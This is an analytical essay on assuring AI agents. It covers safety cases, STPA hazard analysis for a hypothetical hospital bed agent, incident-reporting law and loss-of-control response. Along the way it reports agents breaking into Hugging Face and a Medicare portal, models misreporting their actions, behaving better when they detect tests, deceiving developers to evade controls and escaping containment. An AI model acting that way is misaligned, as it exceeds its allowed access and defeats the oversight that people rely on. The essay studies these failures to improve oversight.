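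A model that misreports its own actions is dangerous in a hospital, a bank or a power plant, because people in all of them will rely on its reports. The danger was in the model, although Kroll and colleagues could correctly answer that "permission" means nothing until somebody defines what the model may do, and that the test helped only because managers acted on it.

Failing a test of this kind is more informative than passing it. If the bed agent lies about its bookings in a laboratory, the hospital can reject it on that result alone, but if it passes, the hospital still has to find out what will happen on the wards.

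### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

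For the bed agent, the main claim might be that it doesn't increase the number of patients who wait for an intensive care bed when it is used on the surgical wards with a bed manager on duty. The hospital could split this into three smaller claims: the agent gets accurate information, it books correctly when the information is accurate, and staff reverse its remaining mistakes before a patient moves. An audit of the booking system could support the first claim, tests of the model could support the second, and a trial on the wards could support the third.

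The smaller claims must together imply the main one, and here they don't. The agent could follow its own rules without error and still give the last intensive care bed to a patient with a planned admission an hour before an emergency arrives. The argument also needs a claim about how many beds the agent keeps free.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in arguing that a system is safe. In their method, Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a *defeater*, a recorded doubt, to any part of the argument. For example, a nurse might object that the trial ran in June, while the hospital is fullest in January. The writers of the case must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished. Critics can also write a *counter-case* arguing for the opposite conclusion.

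Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much a piece of evidence should change anyone's mind. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is safe. If a safe agent would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 80% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 54%. A pass is even weaker evidence if the model can tell when somebody is testing it and behaves better then.

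### What aircraft engineering can lend to AI

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, explain how engineers develop a critical system such as an autopilot. The engineers describe the environment, decide what the system should do, look for hazards and set safety requirements. They then check that those requirements deal with every hazard. They do all this before they specify how the system will work, build it and verify that it meets the specification. The safety case brings all of this together.

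According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in verification. They trace crashes to earlier steps, especially the check on the requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers didn't deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing had argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. Relying on that record was close to the mistake made with the Ariane 5's guidance software. Such mistakes help explain why the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

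The process fits general-purpose AI models badly. Their developers don't know whether a customer will use a model to manage hospital beds or to write poems, so they can't describe the environment or list its hazards. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, so it is also difficult to specify and verify. The only remaining step is the safety case, which was supposed to combine the results of the others.

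Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that model developers work through some representative uses in detail, and that the companies building products on the models carry out the early steps for their own products. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* excludes those companies from its definition of a developer. The hospital would learn little from a developer's safety case alone about whether the model is safe to use for its beds.

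The most useful idea to borrow from older industries is probably the *guard*, a simple program, separate from the AI and much easier to check, that blocks dangerous actions. Protection systems in nuclear plants work from a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, without a detailed picture of the core. A guard on the booking system could likewise block any attempt by the agent to put two patients in one bed, whatever the reason for the attempt. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI companies' safety frameworks rely instead on adjusting the model, which "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

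A guard stops only what its designers thought of, and it needs accurate information as much as the agent does. It also has to run somewhere the agent can't change it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face first took control of a server they were only supposed to fetch software from.

Engineers may require that a catastrophic failure happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single system. Engineers can reach that confidence because they understand the design, which isn't yet possible with a trained model.

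The hospital needs less than that, but even a modest target takes a long time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the agent's bookings cause harm, the hospital would need about 30,000 bookings in a row without any harm. At 100 bookings a day, that takes 300 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the hospital will never finish counting unless it can show that results from the old model apply to the new one.

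### Finding hazards with STPA

Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis one of the hardest steps. Leveson's four-step method for it, STPA, is based on STAMP, her model of safety as a control problem.

First, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and list the hazards that could lead to them. For the bed agent, the loss is a patient's death or serious injury. The two hazards are that a patient has no bed where staff can give the care they need, and that a patient is in a bed that exposes them to danger.

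Next, they draw the *control structure*, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The bed manager sets rules for the agent and can overrule it. The agent changes the booking system, and nurses and porters move patients according to what the system shows. Feedback comes from nurses, who record when a bed is empty and clean, and from the operating theatres. The agent's only information about the hospital comes from these records, so it can't check whether a bed is really empty.

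In the third step of STPA, the analysts check four ways that each action a controller can perform could lead to a hazard.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example for the bed agent | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't do it when it is needed | The agent doesn't reserve an intensive care bed for a patient whose operation requires one | 1 |
| Doing it is dangerous | The agent moves a patient with a contagious infection into a room with someone whose immune system is weak | 2 |
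| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends for a new patient before the last one has left the bed | 1 |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent stops holding an intensive care bed while its patient is still in surgery | 1 |

Each *unsafe control action* includes the circumstances that make it unsafe. Releasing an intensive care bed is usually harmless, and the hospital needs the agent to do it. The fourth possibility applies only to actions that last for some time, such as holding a bed.

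Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. The agent could release the bed too soon because the operation overran and the booking system shows only the planned finishing time. Or the hospital may have told it to keep beds full, so it treats an empty reserved bed as waste. The analysts also ask how a correct action could fail to have its effect. For example, the agent may hold the bed properly, but a nurse may agree over the phone to give it to an emergency patient.

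These scenarios lead to three requirements that can be met without a better model. Theatre staff should record when an operation is running late. A hold should end only when the patient arrives or a named person cancels it, and a guard can enforce that. Nurses should enter phone bookings before anyone moves.

The analysts repeat the exercise for the human controllers. The bed manager might approve 40 changes at once without reading them, which would make the review a weak defence, like code reviews overwhelmed by AI-generated code.

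Several researchers have tried STPA on AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside an AI company, and concluded that it can reveal causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues tried it on three kinds of system, from a simple statistical model to a generative one, and found that its steps applied with a few adaptations. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), Doshi and colleagues proposed that developers turn hazards identified with STPA into rules that software enforces on an agent's use of tools and data.

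This is encouraging, but researchers ran all three exercises to see whether the method could work. None of them shows that using STPA led an AI system to hurt fewer people. A fairer test would give several teams the same system, randomly assign them different methods, and later check which teams had predicted the problems that occurred.

Kroll and colleagues recommend more work on STAMP and STPA, but they don't know whether the methods need changing for systems that learn from examples instead of following written instructions. They also worry that the more detailed an analysis is, the more readily people will take it as proof that the system is safe.

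### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have identified this danger.

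In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors. The people who worked on it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the job as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented its work to the customer as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% unclassified.

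In Hollnagel's terms, the safety case described work-as-imagined. A safety case for the bed agent could fail in the same way if it claimed that the bed manager reviews every change, when a visitor at three in the morning would find one manager covering several wards and approving everything.

The inquiry looked at this safety case because the aircraft had exploded, so its findings can't show how often safety cases fail this badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them shorter and easier to understand, and have the people who run the system produce them.

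AI shows signs of a similar problem. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes the resignation of David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He said the company rushed from one launch to the next without leaving enough room for care, and that the problem was its culture, not a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is only one person's account, but Robinson knew better than almost anyone how those reports were written.

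### Keeping the case up to date

An accurate safety case can become wrong within months even if its text stays the same. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want AI developers to update their cases often. They helped with an American military research programme that stored evidence as data instead of documents, so that software could feed new test results into the argument. Some of the tools were immature, but Bloomfield and Rushby think the programme showed that more automation is feasible.

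Each claim in a safety case needs a measurement that could show it to be false. Suppose the hospital claims in its safety case that staff have to correct no more than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's bookings. After 4,000 bookings, they have corrected 8. If the claim were true, 8 or more corrections would happen by chance only about one time in 20. That doesn't disprove the claim, but it is a good reason to find out what has changed, and perhaps to make the agent ask before each booking in the meantime.

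AI companies already collect some of the data they would need to show that a system is safe in use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. The company could use the alerts to test a claim such as "agents rarely try to get round their restrictions", provided that it also measures how many attempts the monitors miss.

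On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training that rewards the model for good results) on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge with each model, which makes it harder to argue that a model is safe than that an aircraft or nuclear plant is.

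It makes sense to require a safety case for training as well as for release, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't a product. The developer also controls the whole environment during training, which is unusual. OpenAI can describe its own servers and staff much better than its customers' hospitals, so the early steps of the engineering process are more feasible for training.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial journalist's summary of the proposal, the documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone other than the author would write a dissent looking for flaws, and the training team would have to respond. Several senior leaders would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if staff left an important alert unanswered for too long. It would also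 pause if someone discovered a new problem that undermined the case, such as a security hole.

The automatic pauses may be the best part of this, because they don't depend on a tired engineer or an ambitious manager deciding to stop. The dissent is less certain to help, since Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the disagreement wasn't genuine.

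OpenAI has had genuine dissent as well. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the incidents of 2026, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives ignored them, and the article's AI-generated summary says they did so to meet release deadlines. Under the new proposal, the training team would have to answer such a warning, but only senior leaders could veto the run, and they may be under the same pressure.

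By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, a test that the claim of containment could fail.

Outsiders will also check some of the claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether tough tests can provoke such subversion. The team will also test whether it has happened during internal use and whether monitors would detect the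 reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined. The restriction on what employees say is a serious limit, because talking to them is one of the main ways to learn how work-as-done differs from the documents.

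### Evidence from everyday use

Resilience engineers would want a safety case to include evidence about how people cope when the system does something wrong. They would start by observing the system in use, which airlines and hospitals have shown is feasible. Apollo's study of internal use will apply part of this idea to AI, but no AI company seems to have published an equivalent of the airlines' cockpit audits.

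Near misses are another source of evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both searched old test runs for break-ins, but only after something had gone wrong. thezvi wants OpenAI to count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. That would produce near-miss figures routinely. A company would also have to publish the number of runs so that outsiders could work out a rate.

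Software companies can already act on such counts through *site reliability engineering*. Managers agree in advance on a service's *error budget*, the amount of failure it may have in a given period. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up those minutes, the team delays new features until the service is reliable again. Kroll and colleagues see this as proof that technology companies can bind themselves to a limit. Leaders can usually override the budget, but the practice deliberately makes that difficult.

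A hospital could limit how many wrong bookings the agent may make each month, and stop extending it to more wards when it exceeds the limit. This works for small, frequent errors that people can undo. It would be a bad way to manage break-ins at other companies, because no number of those should be treated as acceptable.

A third kind of evidence comes from testing whether people can recover from failures. In *chaos engineering*, software companies deliberately cause failures in live services to see whether the service and its staff can handle them. OpenAI's attempts to break its own containment are related, but they test the barriers more than the people who respond to alarms.

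The hospital could simulate a busy shift and slip in 50 wrong bookings. Suppose staff correct 45 of them before a patient would have moved. They missed 10%, though with so few bookings the true figure could be from about 3% to 22%. If 2.1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, about 1 in 500 decisions would be wrong and go uncorrected, with a plausible range of 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 220. This is a rough estimate, but it describes the hospital's risk much better than a score of 999 out of 1,000 does.

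The same exercise can test how much safety depends on spare staff capacity, which no published AI safety case seems to have done. The hospital would repeat the simulation with one fewer nurse. If staff now correct only 30 of the 50 wrong bookings, the safety case holds only for a fully staffed ward. On nights when a nurse is missing, the agent should have to ask before changing anything.

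## How should developers and regulators prepare for AI failures they did not foresee?

If the hospital finds that its bed agent is unsafe on nights when a ward is short-staffed, it can restrict the agent on those nights, but it can't write a rule for a failure nobody has imagined. It could search harder for dangers before they cause harm, which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called *anticipation* in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Or it could keep enough staff, time and backup equipment to cope with whatever happens, which he called *resilience*.

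Wildavsky thought governments relied too heavily on anticipation. Many predicted dangers never arrive, and money spent on them isn't available for the ones that do. Requiring people to prove that something is harmless before they try it also takes away the chance to learn from small mistakes. But he accepted that anticipation works better when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it.

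Whether to prevent known failures or improve the response to all failures depends on how much harm unforeseen failures cause. Suppose the failures a hospital knows about would injure 60 patients a year, and unforeseen failures would injure 40. With the same money, the hospital could prevent half of the known failures, sparing 30 patients, or improve its response to every failure, sparing 40% of all 100 patients, or 40. If unforeseen failures injured only 10 patients a year, the better response would spare 28 of 70, and prevention would be slightly better. The hospital can use its records to estimate the harm from known failures, but it can only guess at the harm from unforeseen ones.

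### The case for more response capacity

AI will probably produce many surprises. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects "normal AI accidents" because companies are adding fast, unpredictable agents to systems that Perrow already considered prone to accidents. Jackson argues that a country that recovers well could therefore gain more from AI than a rival that adopted it sooner. This argument relies on hypothetical scenarios, and Perrow's theory is hard to test. But the argument doesn't require accidents to be inevitable, only common and expensive.

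*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention. The policies explain what a company will do when its own model becomes more dangerous, but not how it will work with cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments if prevention fails. For example, nobody has agreed who would act if a model copied itself out of a company's systems but could not improve itself further, so the people responsible might first discuss it during the crisis.

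Mengesha thinks this gap persists because whoever pays for spare capacity gets only part of the benefit. Jackson's argument suggests companies have more reason to invest than Mengesha implies. Both can be right, because a hospital gains a lot from being able to manage its beds without the agent, while the company that sells the agent may gain little from the hospital's backup plan.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority that would publish scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for them, each stating what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. It might find that an AI company expects a cloud provider to shut down a stolen model immediately, while the provider plans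 to wait for a court order. Organisations could also post bonds that they would lose if they didn't act as promised.

Mengesha admits that organisations might file plans they can't or won't carry out, or think that filing a plan is enough preparation. Companies might also influence which scenarios the authority chooses. Even an honest plan describes work-as-imagined, so the regular exercises in Mengesha's proposal matter more than the filings. An unannounced phone call at three in the morning would show whether someone with the power to act answers. The same phone numbers and spare staff would be useful in many emergencies, including those that no registry could list because nobody foresaw them.

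There is little evidence about how well such preparations work for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. Preparations can also fail because of a weakness in another system. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept staff from getting to work, so flights were still late.

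### Stopping an AI system that nobody controls

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) presents a plan for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If control can still be regained, responders first contain the system by cutting off the computers, networks or power it needs. They then have to remove the threat before restoring any of these, or the danger will return.

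Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit-breakers* for accidents, such as automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. These stop a system automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. If an AI were resisting its operators, people would escalate their response in steps and keep each measure in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

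The distinction is sensible, but responders may not know in the first hour which kind of incident they face. Weeks after agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators still disagreed about what the agents had been trying to do.

Automatic shutdowns can also be triggered by mistake. If a circuit-breaker makes one check a day and trips wrongly once in 10,000 checks, it will give a false alarm about every 27 years. If 1,000 data centres each have one, a false alarm will occur somewhere about every ten days. That rate is tolerable if each false alarm stops a single data centre for an hour, but not if it cuts off a country's electricity. Gruetzemacher mostly leaves the most drastic measures to political leaders because shutting down power and other critical infrastructure could affect billions of people.

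A response plan is no use if regaining control would be impossible. For such cases, Gruetzemacher proposes building equipment that an AI can't take over, for example with physical switches that let people shut down energy supplies. The paper calls this resilience, but Wildavsky would probably call much of it anticipation, because engineers have to work out beforehand how an AI might take control.

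### When there is no second try

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can put things right. Mengesha concedes that as AI failures become more severe and leave less time to respond, learning by doing may be "undesirable or infeasible". Bengio and colleagues also describe releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as irreversible. A hospital can switch off its bed agent the afternoon it fails, but a developer can't recall published weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

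People can learn some of the lessons of an accident from near misses, without the loss. Suppose each dangerous event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe and otherwise ends as a near miss. There is then about a 90% chance of 100 near misses before the first catastrophe. But if people notice only one in ten, it takes about 1,000 dangerous events for them to notice 100 near misses, and the chance that none of those events becomes a catastrophe is only 37%. This is a practical problem, since some organisations whose systems AI agents entered in 2026 noticed nothing. A new model may also fail in a way that no earlier model could, without any near misses first.

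Drills let people practise handling failures that haven't happened. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, recommend testing AI systems under stress in simulations or small trials, where people can recover from a failure. They also claim that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex AI systems, but their mathematics doesn't show this. The theorem they rely on shows that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken picture of the world that makes a disastrous plan look best. It doesn't show that any real system or developer has that picture.

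The advice is good even without the theorem, but a drill can't directly test a failure that nobody has thought of, because somebody has to choose the scenario. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an agent may behave well only during the drill.

A small release exposes fewer people to a new system and makes it easier to withdraw. But a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000. Some failures occur only when many agents interact, so a small release may never produce them. Small increases in risk can also add up. Bengio and colleagues warn that each new open-weight model may add an acceptable amount of risk while the total becomes unacceptable. If every release raised the risk by 5%, the risk would double after about 15 releases. Developers can guard against this by comparing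 each model's risk with a fixed limit as well as with the previous model's.

These replies justify using trial and error only where people can stop and undo what they have started, so developers should need much stronger evidence before taking steps that can't be reversed. A developer could, for example, run a model on its own servers for several months before deciding whether to publish the weights. The model could still cause an irreversible accident during that time, but the company could at least withdraw it if it found a serious problem.

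### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after air traffic control cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

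The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Because pilots might not confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, NASA took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential accounts of what went wrong to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Analysts read each report, sometimes phone the person who sent it, and remove anything that could identify that person. They send alerts about urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database.

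Reporting also gives people limited immunity. The FAA won't fine pilots or suspend their licences for breaking a rule if they did it unintentionally, reported it within ten days, and have no violation on record from the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The policy resembles a just culture, but its terms are fixed in advance.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It makes recommendations but can't write rules or fine anyone. It can therefore criticise the FAA's rules without criticising its own work, and people may be more willing to speak to an investigator who can't punish them.

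Aviation's confidential reporting system can't show how often something happens, because people choose what to report. Airlines need observers on ordinary flights to measure that. AI also lacks some of the conditions that make confidential reporting work in aviation. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, which AI engineers don't have. Engineers are more likely to fear for their jobs, so they need protection from their employers more than from a regulator.

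Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, while someone who follows an AI's bad advice may never find out that it was bad. Lessons about an aircraft stay useful for decades because airlines keep flying the same type, but AI companies may replace a model within months. A detailed public report about how an agent escaped could also help attackers. No investigator of AI accidents has powers like the Safety Board's; METR, for example, examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation.

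Governments could start by asking a body with no power to punish anyone to collect confidential reports from engineers, contractors and users, and to warn other companies about any weakness they reveal. The body could keep technical details private until the companies had fixed the weakness.

### What the law makes companies report

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

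| Law | What companies must report | To whom | How fast | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Confidentiality; EU whistleblower rules |
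| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Confidentiality; EU whistleblower rules |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests; protection for some employees |
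| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No separate whistleblower rules |

These laws protect confidential information and some of the people who speak up, but none offers immunity comparable to the FAA's, so a company that reports its own mistake may still face a penalty for it.

It is unclear when the European duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems will take effect in practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, doesn't list incident reporting among the delayed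 provisions. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when lawmakers had only a provisional deal, counted it among the postponed duties. The duty may legally apply before the rules that define high-risk systems do, but it will probably have little effect until then.

General-purpose models have had their own rules since August 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the changes, the Office can now demand information, evaluate models and fine their developers. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

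act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines for these models in more detail. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They then update the report every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting in stages is a good idea, because a company can say what it knows and correct it later. It then has less excuse to wait until it understands everything, as OpenAI did after its agent broke into the Medicare portal.

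But these deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days would not have helped OpenAI discover the Medicare breach sooner. A company that searches its records less thoroughly will also find fewer incidents to report.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which could help if the auditors check how hard a company looks for incidents. Auditors who read only the company's policies will learn how managers imagine the work. They would learn more by choosing 100 past alerts at random and finding out what staff did about each one. If staff had mishandled 3% of all alerts, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mishandled alert.

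### Near misses and ordinary work

The European Commission says reporting should help "detect risks early". But under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an event is a serious incident only if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. If the bed agent gives away a bed that a patient still needs, and a nurse corrects the mistake in time, the supplier doesn't have to report it. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many terms vague or undefined, so companies may disagree about which harms count.

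Other parts of the EU Act come closer to covering near misses. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to collect data on how their systems perform in use. A hospital will have to tell the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think such a system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, which could cover a series of near misses. But the hospital must also stop using the system, which gives a busy hospital a reason not to investigate closely. This duty is among those postponed to December 2027 or later.

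California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so SB 53 would probably have required OpenAI to report it only if that exception applied, which is debatable. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These may reveal some dangers before anyone is hurt, but they reflect the companies' own judgements.

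None of the three reporting laws seems to require regular figures on ordinary work. A regulator could ask each developer every quarter how many agent runs it had, how many serious alerts these produced, and how often staff stopped a run. These figures would help regulators tell a rare mistake from a routine one. But if regulators punished companies for high numbers, companies would soon classify fewer alerts as serious. Companies would report more honestly if regulators used the figures mainly to decide what to investigate, and penalised false figures instead of high ones.

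### Local judgement and accountability

Detailed rules can protect people's freedom to adapt. Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply, suppliers will have to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore, override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bed manager could then refuse the agent's suggestions without first persuading the supplier. But a manager who has to approve 40 changes at once can make little use of this freedom, and EU regulators cannot work out the right number for every ward.

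Looser rules leave such decisions to people who know the ward, but they also make it easier for a company to do very little. Under the European Union's amended law, companies must "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This is reasonable in that a porter and a radiologist need different training, but a company could show everyone the same short video and claim that it had taken measures. Regulators would do better to ask for evidence that the training works, such as how many planted errors staff catch, and let each hospital decide how to teach them.

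Calls for "resilience" can also shift responsibility away from AI companies. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that technology companies have used the word when opposing regulation. They also mention the objection that calls for resilience amount to telling people affected by AI to adjust to whatever companies release. If the agent's supplier tells hospitals to be resilient to the agent's mistakes, the hospitals pay for the extra nurses on top of what they pay the supplier for the agent.

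Simons and colleagues propose assessing how companies help others cope with failures, for example by providing detection tools and support when something goes wrong. They tried this on Microsoft's public documents. This is a useful start, but such documents only describe what a company says it offers. To find out whether the help works, someone would have to ask customers who had needed it.

California's SB 53 has a related weakness. Large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine developers that don't follow theirs. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also encourages vague promises, which are harder to break. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers for action because these limit managers' later decisions. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic has said it may lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches the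 same level of capability without them. Publishing that condition is better than hiding it, but the condition still weakens the commitment.

Regulators could instead set a few duties that hardly depend on local conditions. Developers would have to notify the people affected by an incident, preserve the records, and make sure somebody on shift can stop the system. They would decide how to organise this themselves. Staff who departed from a plan in an emergency would write down their reasons as soon as they could, and reviewers would judge their actions by what they knew at the time. Managers usually have longer to decide, so if they want to relax a safeguard, they can explain beforehand why it is safe, and the regulator can hold them to that explanation if it turns out to be wrong.
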